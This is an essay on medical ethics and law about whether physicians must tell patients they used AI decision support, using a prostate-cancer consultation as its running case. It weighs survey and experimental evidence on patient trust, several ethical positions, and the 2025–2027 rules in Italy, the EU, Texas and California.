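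The figure for scheduling is a reason not to treat the other figures as evidence of materiality. Hardly anyone would choose between surgery and active surveillance based on how the clinic booked the appointment. People can want to know something because they are curious, expect courtesy, or feel uneasy about AI in general.

*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a later report on the same survey, found that 60 per cent of respondents were uncomfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, twice as many as were comfortable. But only 36 per cent expected AI to make patients' health worse. At least 45 per cent therefore wanted to know about AI diagnoses without expecting AI to make patients' health worse.

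Patients who have faced the decision themselves are more divided. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 patients with localised prostate cancer at a Belgian university hospital. They described a hypothetical AI tool that would help decide whether a man needs a biopsy. About 71 per cent of the patients agreed that such tools could improve diagnosis, but only 45 per cent wanted to use one themselves. Another 45 per cent were uncertain, and 10 per cent did not want to use one.

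The researchers also interviewed 16 patients. One did not care whether his physician used AI, and compared it to a plumber's tools, which he never asks about. He said he trusted the physician. Another said he would prefer to know, because he would then understand that the opinion was the physician's own but influenced by AI.

The plumber comparison works well for a scanner but less well for advice. A householder may not care which wrench the plumber uses, but would probably like to know, before paying for a new boiler, that the plumber recommended it only because an app did. Similarly, the patient who preferred to know was asking what part AI had played in the opinion.

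The 11 physicians in the study also disagreed. Some thought that respect for autonomy required them to mention AI when it contributed to a decision. Others feared confusing patients or alarming them with false positives that would lead to unnecessary procedures. One urologist described giving patients the main line of reasoning and leaving out discussions that might unsettle them. This policy would apply to disagreements between colleagues as well as to those with software.

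### Trusting the doctor less

There is now some experimental evidence that people's aversion to algorithms extends to the people who use them. Hatherley wrote in 2024 that there was none. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. Some did not mention AI, while others said that the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a five-point scale, willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 when the advertisement did not mention AI, 3.32 when it mentioned administrative use, and about 3.15 when it mentioned diagnosis or treatment. Participants also rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathic.

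These differences were small and depended little on what the AI did. Ratings for administrative use did not differ significantly from those for diagnosis or treatment, although administrative software may have no influence on medical advice. Some participants seem to have reacted to the mention of AI itself.

Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, ran a similar experiment with 1,030 US adults. Some participants saw advertisements for doctors who used AI for diagnosis and therapy, and others saw ones for doctors who never did. Participants again gave lower ratings to the doctors who used AI. They were less willing to book with these doctors or follow their treatment plans, and more inclined to seek a second opinion. In an exploratory analysis, the penalty was larger on most measures among people under 45.

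A promise never to use AI may attract people who dislike it, which would widen the gap between the two groups. But the 2025 experiment included no such promise and still found a penalty. Doctors may judge one another just as harshly. Medical Economics (2025) describes a Johns Hopkins study in which physicians considered peers less skilled if they appeared to rely on generative AI.

An advertisement gives people very little information about how a doctor uses AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) gave participants more. They asked 489 people in Germany, and then another 570 in a second experiment, to imagine being the patient in four eye consultations. In some versions the AI only highlighted features of the retinal image, and in others it also suggested a diagnosis. The second experiment also varied whether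 the doctor made her own assessment before seeing the AI's output. The table gives the average ratings from that experiment, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decisions | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Highlighted features, seen together with the image | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Highlighted features, seen after her own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
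| Suggested diagnosis, seen together with the image | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen after her own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

Participants trusted the doctor's decisions less with AI than without it only when she saw a suggested diagnosis without first making her own assessment. When the AI only highlighted features, they trusted her decisions more than when she worked without it. In written comments, participants worried that a wrong suggestion would bias the doctor, an effect found in experiments on automation bias. The participants were mostly women and averaged about 25 years old, so they are a poor match for the older patients who usually have some of these eye diseases.

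People who already know their doctor may react differently. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* reports on focus groups about AI for heart disease. Participants generally said that learning that their provider used AI would not change their opinion of the provider, and many took it as a sign that the physician was keeping up to date. The fictitious advertisements involved no existing relationship with a doctor, and Schaffernak and colleagues deliberately set their consultations in unfamiliar clinics.

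Patients may also care whether the AI agreed with the doctor. *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 135 US adults had an online therapy session with a chatbot that played a human doctor. Participants found the doctor's assessment more credible when an AI system agreed with it. When the AI disagreed, they saw more uncertainty in the medicine and thought the doctor was lazier. A doctor who mentions AI only when it supports her could therefore make her advice more persuasive without helping the patient decide for himself.

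### Choosing differently

Lower trust does not meet Findley's test unless it changes what patients consent to. The experiments with advertisements measured willingness to book an appointment, which is a choice of doctor, not treatment. Reis and colleagues also asked about following the doctor's treatment plan in the experiment that compared doctors who used AI with doctors who never did, but participants did not know what the plan was or what illness it was for.

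Average ratings also don't show how many people would change their minds. A fall from 3.61 to 3.15 could mean that a few people turned firmly against the doctor, or that many people became slightly less keen but would have booked anyway.

Schaffernak and colleagues gave participants a diagnosis and a recommendation to consider. In both experiments, participants' willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly between any use of AI and no AI. In the second, they were less willing to follow a doctor who saw the AI's suggested diagnosis together with the image than one who saw only highlighted features. This is some evidence that how a doctor uses AI affects whether patients accept her advice, but it is not evidence that using AI in itself does.

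The result may not apply to decisions where the options are more evenly matched. Each imagined consultation ended with a worrying finding that called for action, and most people were already willing to follow the advice. They may have thought it safer to accept treatment even if they disliked how the doctor had reached her view. A man choosing between prostate surgery and surveillance has two reasonable options, so a small loss of confidence in the recommendation might change his choice.

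One of the Belgian patients described the kind of reaction that Findley and co-authors have in mind. He thought patients should hear about AI so that they could decide about an intervention "depending on whether AI comes into play or not". But a remark in a focus group doesn't show how many patients would act this way, or whether he would do so himself if he needed the intervention.

### Software compared with colleagues and guidelines

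Yam, Reis, Schaffernak and their co-authors report results for AI but not for guidelines, a doctor's colleagues or a doctor's own experience, so their findings don't test the comparison on which the parity argument depends. Someone who wants to know that AI contributed to his diagnosis might equally want to know that one of his doctor's colleagues did.

Pew's respondents might also want to hear about older tools such as drug-interaction alerts. Doctors have long used these without telling patients, as the physician Ashoo (2026) points out in *Disclosure Without Control*. A family doctor might also lose some appointments if she advertised that she looks things up in textbooks.

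An experiment could test the comparison directly. Researchers would ask men to imagine that they have early prostate cancer, and show each man a consultation in which a surgeon recommends an operation. She would give the same reasons and describe the same risks each time, and only her account of what had informed her recommendation would vary. She would tell some men nothing about this, and tell the others that she had drawn on a machine-learning system, a senior colleague, a national guideline or the outcomes of her last thirty patients. Each man would choose surgery or surveillance, and only afterwards say how much he trusted her and whether he had wanted to know the source.

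Suppose half of the men who hear nothing choose surgery. Researchers would need about 390 men in each group, or nearly 2,000 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 40 per cent in another group at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Such a study would be larger than any experiment described here, but smaller than Pew's survey.

The researchers should also give some of the men reliability figures for both sources, and make the figures equal. If naming the machine changed more choices than naming the colleague only among men who weren't given the figures, those men were probably assuming that the machine was less reliable, and its accuracy would be the useful thing to disclose. If it changed more choices even among men given equal figures, they were reacting to the machine itself. If naming a colleague changed as many choices as naming the machine, that would support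 parity, though it might also mean that surgeons should mention their colleagues more often.

### Whether preferences can create a duty

Hatherley thinks data about patients' preferences cannot determine what clinicians ought to disclose. Preferences change, and patients sometimes act on information that should not matter. He imagines a homophobic society in which many patients would change their consent decisions if they learned that their clinician was gay. If information were material whenever it would change patients' decisions, clinicians there would have to disclose their sexuality, which is plainly unacceptable.

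Pew's results lend some support to his point about instability. According to Yam and colleagues, the share of adults under 30 who expected AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2026. Adults aged 65 and over became more optimistic, and overall public opinion hardly changed. A duty based on such opinions might have to differ between generations and change every few years.

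The homophobic society is a good counterexample to Findley's test, but it does not show that preferences about software deserve no weight. Unlike a program, a gay doctor has a claim to privacy and to protection from discrimination. His sexuality also has no bearing on the quality of his advice, whereas a program may have produced the advice. The example is closer to the reaction of people who thought less of a doctor for using AI in administration, which need not affect their treatment either.

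Hatherley also argues that materiality depends on what a reasonable patient would consider significant, and that a reasonable patient would not reject an accurate algorithm out of bias. Cohen, too, sees the reasonable patient as partly a moral construct. On this view, a poll can show what worries patients, but someone still has to judge which of those worries a doctor should have to address.

Some of the worries are sensible. It is irrational to avoid an algorithm that you know is more accurate than the alternative, but the advertisements did not mention accuracy, and a doctor who says nothing leaves her patients just as uninformed. Schaffernak and colleagues' participants had good reason to be cautious, because a doctor might follow a wrong suggestion, and their trust was no longer reduced when the doctor made her own assessment first. A reasonable patient could attach significance to whether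 she had done so. He would have the same reason to ask whether his doctor had looked at the scan before hearing a colleague's opinion.

The UK Supreme Court recognised in Mrs Montgomery's case that an individual patient's concerns can matter even if most patients do not share them. Similar reasoning applies to a man who has told his surgeon that he would decide differently if AI were involved, although the use of software is not itself a risk. The surgeon should tell him whether AI was involved and what it contributed, so that he can judge whether that is a good reason to change his mind.

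A rule that required every doctor to mention software would also affect patients who had no such concern. The experiments with advertisements, in which a bare mention of AI put people off, give some support to Cohen's warning that singling out machine learning is not neutral. If doctors had to disclose advice from software but not from colleagues, some patients might leave a careful doctor with a good system for a less accurate doctor with none. Silence is not neutral either, because some of the 37 per cent of Americans who think that no provider has used AI in their care are probably wrong and won't find out unless someone tells them.

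Pruski suggests that a majority's wish might be reason enough to require disclosure, in which case nobody has to decide what a reasonable patient would want. The 72 per cent in Pew's survey who consider disclosure very important are the kind of majority he has in mind. An obvious difficulty is the homophobic society, where a majority might support a rule that wrongs gay doctors. A rule requiring disclosure of software would not wrong anyone in that way, so a legislature could reasonably adopt one because the public wants it, provided it did not cost too much or crowd out more useful information.

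The same reasoning might extend to scheduling software, which a majority also want to hear about. It supports a different conclusion from Findley's. A majority's wish can justify a new rule, but it is not evidence that patients treated before the rule lacked the information they needed for valid consent.

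## What patients should be told, and what the law requires

Legislators who want to act on the public's wish to be told about software still have to decide which systems doctors must disclose, when, and in how much detail. Proposals from ethicists and lawyers range from no general duty to disclose to a requirement that doctors tell every patient before the software runs.

### No duty to volunteer the information

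Hatherley rejects a general duty to disclose partly because disclosure could help hospitals and developers shift blame onto patients. A clinician who announced every use might also seem to have done her due diligence, which would make careless use more acceptable. Hatherley would rather prevent the harm by having hospitals run a system silently at first, audit it for bias, and keep checking it after installation.

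Before a clinic will treat them, patients must sign a long form covering billing, security and much else. Spector-Bagdady and London call this practice "front-door consent." Adding a line about AI to such a form would probably protect the clinic more than the patient.

But the objection is stronger against asking for consent than against giving information. A patient who consents to surgery accepts its known risks, and a hospital might try to claim that he also accepted the risks of its software. A physician who tells him "the program suggested surgery, and I agree because of the size of your tumour" doesn't ask him to accept anything, and she takes responsibility for the advice. Cohen also suggests that having to disclose may change how physicians and hospitals behave, even if patients don't understand what they are told. For example, a hospital has a reason to monitor a program if it must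 describe how it does so.

Hatherley's alternative also relies on work that some hospitals may be unable to do. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* summarises a comment in which Cohen and co-authors welcomed guidance from the Coalition for Health AI and the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals. They warned, however, that many hospitals, especially rural ones with few resources, might not be able to carry out an independent bias audit. Patients at those hospitals should not have to check the software themselves, but they can't assume that anyone else has checked it.

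Cohen's exception for false denials implies that a physician can have a duty to answer honestly about using AI, even without a duty to volunteer it. Disclosure on request would suit many of the Belgian patients interviewed by Koshmanova and colleagues, for whom AI became relevant only when they needed to understand their condition better, but few patients will know to ask.

A true answer can also mislead. If a patient asks whether a computer chose his treatment, a physician who always follows the program could truthfully say that she makes the final decision. An honest answer would include what the program recommended and whether she would have recommended the same treatment without it.

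### When the software is unproven or hard to overrule

Cohen himself thinks the reasons for disclosure are strongest when a hospital's policy or an insurer's payment rule restricts the physician's freedom to disregard the output, or when she lacks good reason to believe the output is correct. He would have her tell the patient about the restriction or the missing evidence, as well as the use of the software. For example, telling a patient "My hospital makes me justify any departure from this program" is more useful than saying only "I used AI".

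Consent cannot excuse a faulty tool, as Spector-Bagdady and London argue, but many systems that are not faulty have still not been well tested for everyone. Cohen imagines one that recommends breast cancer treatment from mammograms but was trained on data from too few African-American women, who tend to differ from white women in breast density. It might advise them less well than it advises white women and still do better than the alternative, so a woman who is told this has a real decision to make. Cohen compares using such a system to offering a dying patient a drug that has worked on another type of cancer, when there are reasons to hope it will help but too little data to be sure.

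Such a warning is hard to write. Cohen cites Price's view that researchers would need to know far more about how patients and hospitals differ before anyone could write a useful label. The physician may not know about the gap in the data either.

Cohen's two situations also leave out a physician who follows a reliable system from habit, although nobody requires her to. Cohen mentions systems that are "really 'in charge'" among the cases with the best legal prospects, but his ethical recommendation covers only restrictions and missing evidence. This physician's patient is just as mistaken about whose judgement he is getting, so the rule should probably cover habit too.

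### Grading disclosure by risk and by what the patient can do

In *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*, Michelle Mello, Char and Xu proposed a graded rule for tools that a person oversees. Mello sets it out as two questions in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*. The first is how great the risk of physical harm is, given the risk the tool poses, the chance that its errors will reach patients, and how serious the harm could be. The second is whether the patient has a meaningful opportunity to opt out or to change his behaviour to protect his interests. Depending on the answers, the hospital asks the patient's permission to use the tool, tells him about it, or does neither.

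An ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, is an example of a tool that calls for asking the patient's consent. Mello and her co-authors supply a sample consent form for it, and a patient can easily decline. Mello doesn't assign particular tools to the other two levels, but two of the tools she describes seem to fit them.

Mello describes an invented patient, Mr Park, who is recovering from surgery. His hospital's program checks sixty facts in his record every fifteen minutes and alerts a nurse when his risk of sepsis reaches 25 per cent. His underlying illness and the operation have made his vital signs unusual, the program never raises an alert, and he dies of sepsis. The case, which Mello uses to ask who is liable, also bears on what patients should be told. Mr Park probably could not have opted out, but if a nurse had told him that the program might miss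 patients like him, he or his family could have reported a fever sooner. He would have needed the same warning if the nurses had monitored him with a paper chart instead.

A program that predicts whether a patient will need a blood transfusion during surgery could fall under "neither". If the hospital keeps blood available anyway, an error is unlikely to harm the patient, who is under anaesthetic and can't act on the prediction.

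Mello lists six things a hospital should cover when it discloses a tool: that it uses the tool, what the tool does, roughly how it works and what part the clinician plays, why the hospital believes it improves care, how the hospital monitors it (including for different groups of patients), and any choice the patient has. The information about monitoring would matter to a black patient assessed by a prostate program that underestimates risk in black men. According to the Greenwall Foundation, Mello and her colleagues think that disclosing every tool would overwhelm patients and erode their trust. They want hospitals, as organisations, to be open about using AI even when a clinician need not mention it.

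Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* that information can matter even when a patient cannot act on it. Some patients value knowing about AI even if they cannot refuse it, so this scheme gives everyone at least a general notice.

| Level | What the patient receives | Systems covered | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A written notice, for instance on the hospital's website | Low risk | Most systems now in use |
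| Assent | A notice and the chance to say no | Intermediate risk, where refusing does no harm | An ambient scribe |
| Informed consent | A discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives | High risk, or intermediate risk where refusing could do harm | A chatbot proven to make therapy for depression more effective |

Stein and colleagues classify a system as high risk if clinicians are very likely to follow it uncritically, even when they nominally make the decision. This rightly bases disclosure on how much clinicians defer to the system. But a hospital has to assign each system a risk level in advance, and one physician may check an output that her colleague accepts without reading.

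The scheme draws on interviews with twenty members of patient and family advisory councils in one American hospital network. On average, participants agreed strongly that hospitals should inform all patients about AI (4.48 out of 5) but were close to neutral on a right to opt out (3.33). Nearly all were white and most had degrees, so their views are weak evidence of what patients in general think.

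Stein and colleagues also answer the parity argument. Besides opacity and uneven proof of benefit, they mention that AI tools typically prompt an action rather than supply information, and that the tools' advice almost always reaches clinicians unrequested. Unrequested advice does differ from a textbook, because a physician may see it before she has formed her own view. But she may also read a misleading note in the patient's record before then, and a physician who types a question into a language model has requested the answer.

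They rely most on patients' stated wish to know. Yet they do not think a clinician who overrules the output must tell the patient, because the output is then "another input absorbed into existing clinical judgment". This repeats the parity argument almost word for word, and they need to explain why it stops applying when she agrees with the output. Their best answer is that patients trust their clinician to judge the output, which includes overruling it. That answer supports disclosure only when she follows the output without judging it.

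### Systems that take part in the judgement

Rodriguez's Note, *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, would require disclosure when a system plays a meaningful part in the judgement, making the test the system's role rather than the risk. Its Algorithmic Disclosure Rule could work through professional guidance, hospital policy, regulators' labels and patient decision aids.

A rule based on a tool's role in the decision addresses the concern about substituted judgement better than one based on risk, because how dangerous a tool is does not determine whether it replaces the physician's reasoning. But whether the physician used her own judgement in a given consultation cannot be determined from a label on the tool, so she would have to apply the rule each time.

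Rodriguez asks only for an acknowledgement that AI took part. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* also calls for telling patients where AI enters their care, which decisions it can influence, and which remain under human control. The extra detail is worth the time because patients who learn how a doctor used AI can tell whether the doctor used it carefully.

### Disclosure to protect a right to refuse

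Ploug and Holm take the most demanding position, arguing that patients have a right to refuse AI involvement in their diagnosis or treatment planning. Patients cannot refuse something they don't know about, so clinicians would have to tell them whenever AI is involved. Hatherley distinguishes a weak version of this right, which covers only decisions made entirely by a machine, from a strong version, which covers any AI involvement, including decision support.

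According to Hatherley, the argument for the strong version is that patients have a right to act on rational concerns about the future. A concern is rational if the patient can give a consistent explanation of how society might end up in an undesirable state, and that explanation fits the scientific evidence and the judgement of informed people. Ploug and Holm's examples are that AI might outmatch physicians, that a few companies might monopolise diagnosis, and that AI might take control of important institutions.

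Hatherley objects that this right would cover far too much. People have long had rational concerns about the social effects of managed care, which places financial limits on treatment, but they have no right to refuse it. He adds that hospitals would have to maintain parallel systems, such as scanners without machine learning for patients who wanted them. Ploug and Holm allow that in such cases a patient might only be able to demand less use of AI. Hatherley thinks this concession severely weakens the argument.

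The comparison with managed care works better against a right to a separate service than against a request that takes almost no extra work, such as asking a surgeon not to open a program before giving her opinion. Temsah and colleagues similarly distinguish a claim to keep unwanted technology out of one's care from a claim on the hospital's staff, time and equipment. They would have the clinician find out what worries the patient, say which uses of the technology she can avoid, explain what the patient might lose, and record what they agree.

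*Artificial intelligence in hospitals* reports that Ploug and Holm also appeal to the trust between patient and physician and to problems of bias and opacity, grounds that do not depend on the future of society. A woman from a group that a system's developers hardly studied has a better reason to refuse it than someone who fears a monopoly, because the risk is to her own care.

A right to refuse would also require physicians to tell patients about the software before consulting it. Most of the other positions allow a physician to mention it while explaining her recommendation, but by then she has seen its advice and cannot forget it, so the patient can no longer get an unaided opinion from her.

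If AI becomes universal, refusing it could mean going without care. Cohen doesn't think this would violate informed consent if the software improved results for everyone, since patients have no right to diagnostic methods that better ones have replaced. His argument wouldn't cover a patient whom the software served badly, because the older method would not be obsolete for that patient.

Cohen also worries that if physicians always disclose their use of machine learning, patients may distrust good advice and harm themselves by rejecting it. But Spence did not mention the risk of paralysis for a similar reason, and neither did Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician mention the risk of shoulder dystocia. Cohen acknowledges that whether to disclose depends partly on how much paternalism to tolerate. A physician who fears an irrational reaction could give the patient a reason to trust the program by explaining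 how accurate it is.

### What informed consent is for

Cohen also asks why medicine requires informed consent at all. He takes seven purposes of consent from the philosopher Nir Eyal and considers whether each one calls for telling patients about the software.

| Purpose | How it applies to decision support, according to Cohen | Does it favour disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the patient's interests | A typical patient cannot judge whether the software serves his health | Rarely |
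| Autonomy | The answer depends on whether the software is more like an input or a substitute doctor | If it acts as a substitute, and perhaps if it is unproven |
| Preventing abuse | A system built to recommend cheaper, worse care is wrong mainly because of what it recommends | Rarely |
| Trust | Few people would avoid doctors for fear of hidden software | Unclear |
| Self-ownership | It explains why treatment needs permission but says little about advice | No |
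| Non-domination | The software may partly control the physician who advises the patient | If she cannot easily depart from it |
| Personal integrity | It concerns intrusions on the body | No |

Non-domination, the idea that nobody should be under another's arbitrary control, gives the clearest support for disclosure. A patient who accepts his physician's guidance has not agreed to be guided by an insurer that pays only for what a program recommends. Cohen notes that a well-tested program is not arbitrary. Even so, the patient may wrongly believe that his physician is in control, and he would be just as mistaken if the insurer enforced a printed guideline.

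Trust is harder to assess. Cohen takes one argument about it from the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, who argues that Jehovah's Witnesses would avoid hospitals if doctors could give them blood without permission. Cohen doubts that many people fear software that much. The other argument is that a physician owes loyalty to a patient who already trusts her. A physician who chose a cancer drug by asking her five-year-old would betray that trust, but Cohen thinks the main fault would be the unreliable method. The evidence on trust is also mixed, since mentioning AI can put patients off, while a patient who discovers its use later may feel deceived.

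Cohen argues that doctors have a general duty to disclose a fact only if it would matter to a reasonable person in the patient's position, not just to one patient with an unusual personal stake. Cohen imagines a man who lost his brother in a factory accident involving AI and will not let a machine advise on his cancer. The man's doctor may owe him the information once she knows of his concern, but his case would not create a duty to warn every patient.

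### The man with prostate cancer

The positions differ on what the physician who recommended a prostatectomy should do. The table shows how they would probably apply to three versions of the case, assuming the program is well tested.

| Position | She had already decided, and the program agreed | She was undecided and gave it some weight | She would have followed it whatever it recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
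| No general duty (Hatherley) | Need not mention it | Need not mention it | Need not mention it, but she is misusing it |
| Honesty when asked | Only if he asks | Only if he asks | Only if he asks |
| Restriction or weak evidence (Cohen) | Need not mention it | Need not mention it | Tell him if a policy or insurer restricts her |
| Risk and opportunity to act (Mello) | Probably need not mention it | Tell him | Tell him |
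| Three levels (Stein and colleagues) | General notice | Probably seek assent | Seek informed consent |
| Part in the judgement (Rodriguez) | Probably need not mention it | Tell him | Tell him |
| Right to refuse (Ploug and Holm) | Tell him beforehand | Tell him beforehand | Tell him beforehand |

Mello's questions support telling the patient in the second and third versions, because a needless operation could leave him incontinent and he can act on the information by seeking a second opinion or choosing surveillance.

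In the second version, the physician might say, "I was unsure between surgery and monitoring. A program that has predicted well for men treated here put your risk of spread at 15 per cent, and that led me to favour surgery. If you dread incontinence more than most men do, monitoring may suit you better." Saying this takes less than half a minute. The patient can use the risk figure and the remark about incontinence to choose, and he knows the figure came from a program. If a senior colleague had persuaded her instead, she could say so just as briefly.

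In the third version, she cannot honestly say any of this until she has looked at his case herself. Hatherley is right that her main fault is how she uses the program. But if she has not corrected that fault by the time she sees the patient, she should at least tell him that the recommendation comes from the program.

### Current law in Europe and the United States

Laws that mention AI in health care often do not apply to this consultation. Some cover only decisions made without human involvement, or only software that communicates directly with patients. The table lists the main rules as of December 2026.

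| Rule | Date it applies | What it requires | Does it cover a clinician's background use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Law 132/2025, Article 7 | 2025 | Gives patients a right to know about the use of AI | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | August 2026 | People must learn that they are interacting with an AI system | No, direct contact only |
| GDPR, Article 22 | 2018 | Safeguards for decisions based solely on automated processing | No, if a clinician has a meaningful role |
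| Texas, Senate Bill 1188 | September 2025 | Practitioners must tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, including treatment recommendations based on the record | Yes |
| California, Assembly Bill 3030 | January 2025 | A notice on clinical messages written by generative AI, unless a licensed provider has reviewed them | No, messages to patients only |
| California, Senate Bill 503 | January 2027 | Developers and clinics must look for biased effects and reduce them | Yes, but as a duty to manage bias |
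| California, Assembly Bill 1979 | January 2027 | Clinics must take reasonable steps to preserve independent professional judgement | Yes, but as a duty about judgement |

Italy's rule is the broadest. *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025) aims for correct, transparent, responsible and people-centred use of AI. Article 7 describes medical AI as support and leaves the decision to the doctor, so its right to information plainly covers decision support. In *Comunicazione n. 92* (2025), FNOMCeO, the national federation of doctors' professional bodies, drew its members' attention to Article 7. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, read the article as requiring disclosure whenever AI contributes to a patient's care.

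*L 23.09.25, n.132* (2025) states that the law creates no obligations for AI systems beyond those in the EU AI Act. The Act has no general duty to tell patients about decision support, so a doctor who had not mentioned it might cite this clause in defence. But the clause probably concerns the requirements attached to AI systems and models, while Article 7 of the law gives patients a right in their own care, since otherwise that right would add very little.

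The EU AI Act regulates systems according to their risk. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, although a regulation that took effect in July postponed other parts of the Act. A patient who describes symptoms to a hospital chatbot must therefore be told that it is a machine. Article 50(1) does not cover the man with prostate cancer, because he speaks only to his physician.

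The postponed parts of the Act cover high-risk systems. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, systems on the Act's own list, which includes emergency triage, must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems covered by product-safety laws must comply from 2 August 2028. Santangelo and colleagues put AI-enabled medical devices in the second group. Hospitals will have to assign competent staff to oversee high-risk systems, and will have to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. The main transparency requirements entitle the hospital, rather than the patient, to information.

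Emergency triage is an exception, because Article 26(11) of the Act requires organisations to tell people when a listed high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. From December 2027, a patient in an emergency department could have a right to be told about software that only assists a nurse, while a patient deciding whether to have cancer surgery would have no such right under the Act. Patient autonomy does not explain the difference, since the patient considering surgery has much more time to use the information.

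Article 22 of the GDPR applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Santangelo and colleagues think that a clinician's meaningful involvement may mean the article does not cover decision support. The case is harder when a physician signs whatever appears on the screen. If her signature does not count as meaningful involvement, her patient may have rights under Article 22 that he would not have if she had read the output first.

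American rules vary by state. *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, 2026) lists rules on AI use, patient consent and bias. Texas's rules come closest to Italy's, because Senate Bill 1188 covers a practitioner who uses AI to recommend a course of treatment from the patient's record, as the physician in the prostate case did. A second Texas disclosure law, House Bill 149, requires health care providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, so it is less clear how far the law applies to AI used in the background.

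California's two newest laws both cover any AI system whose prediction, classification or recommendation aids decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. Senate Bill 503 also makes developers tell clinics what kinds of data they trained a system on, how they evaluated it, and what risks of bias they know about. The provisions Reed Smith describes govern how clinics choose and use these systems, rather than what physicians tell patients.

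### Whether lawmakers have rejected the parity argument

Italy and Texas have rejected the argument's conclusion. Under Texas Senate Bill 1188, a doctor who asks a program about a patient's record must tell the patient, but the bill imposes no such duty if she asks a colleague. Lawmakers can require disclosure because voters want it, because an unfamiliar technology needs public trust, or because a short notice is easy to give. The laws therefore do not show that either legislature thought software a greater threat to autonomy.

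Article 7 and Senate Bill 1188 seem to be aimed more at openness and trust than at helping patients choose. They refer only to the use of AI, and a doctor could apparently comply in one sentence that left the patient no better able to decide. A rule meant to help patients choose would require doctors to disclose the predicted risk, the evidence behind it, or how far they relied on it. Stein and colleagues defend their own scheme partly on the ground of trust, saying it suits "the current period of AI exceptionalism" and the need to build trust in a new technology. Patients' growing familiarity with AI would weaken that reason but would not lessen a threat to autonomy.

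The European rules on chatbots and automated decisions are compatible with parity because they address software that could lead a patient to believe he is talking to a person, or that decides his treatment without a doctor. Textbooks and remembered lectures can do neither, and Hatherley's argument doesn't cover software that does.

California's new laws support part of the argument. A program's output is one input among others only while the physician uses her own judgement, and Assembly Bill 1979 requires clinics to protect that judgement. Senate Bill 503 deals with bias before the software reaches the patient, as Hatherley recommends. If clinics comply, fewer physicians will simply pass on a program's output. These provisions give no notice to a patient whose physician still does so, and he may not know unless she tells him.
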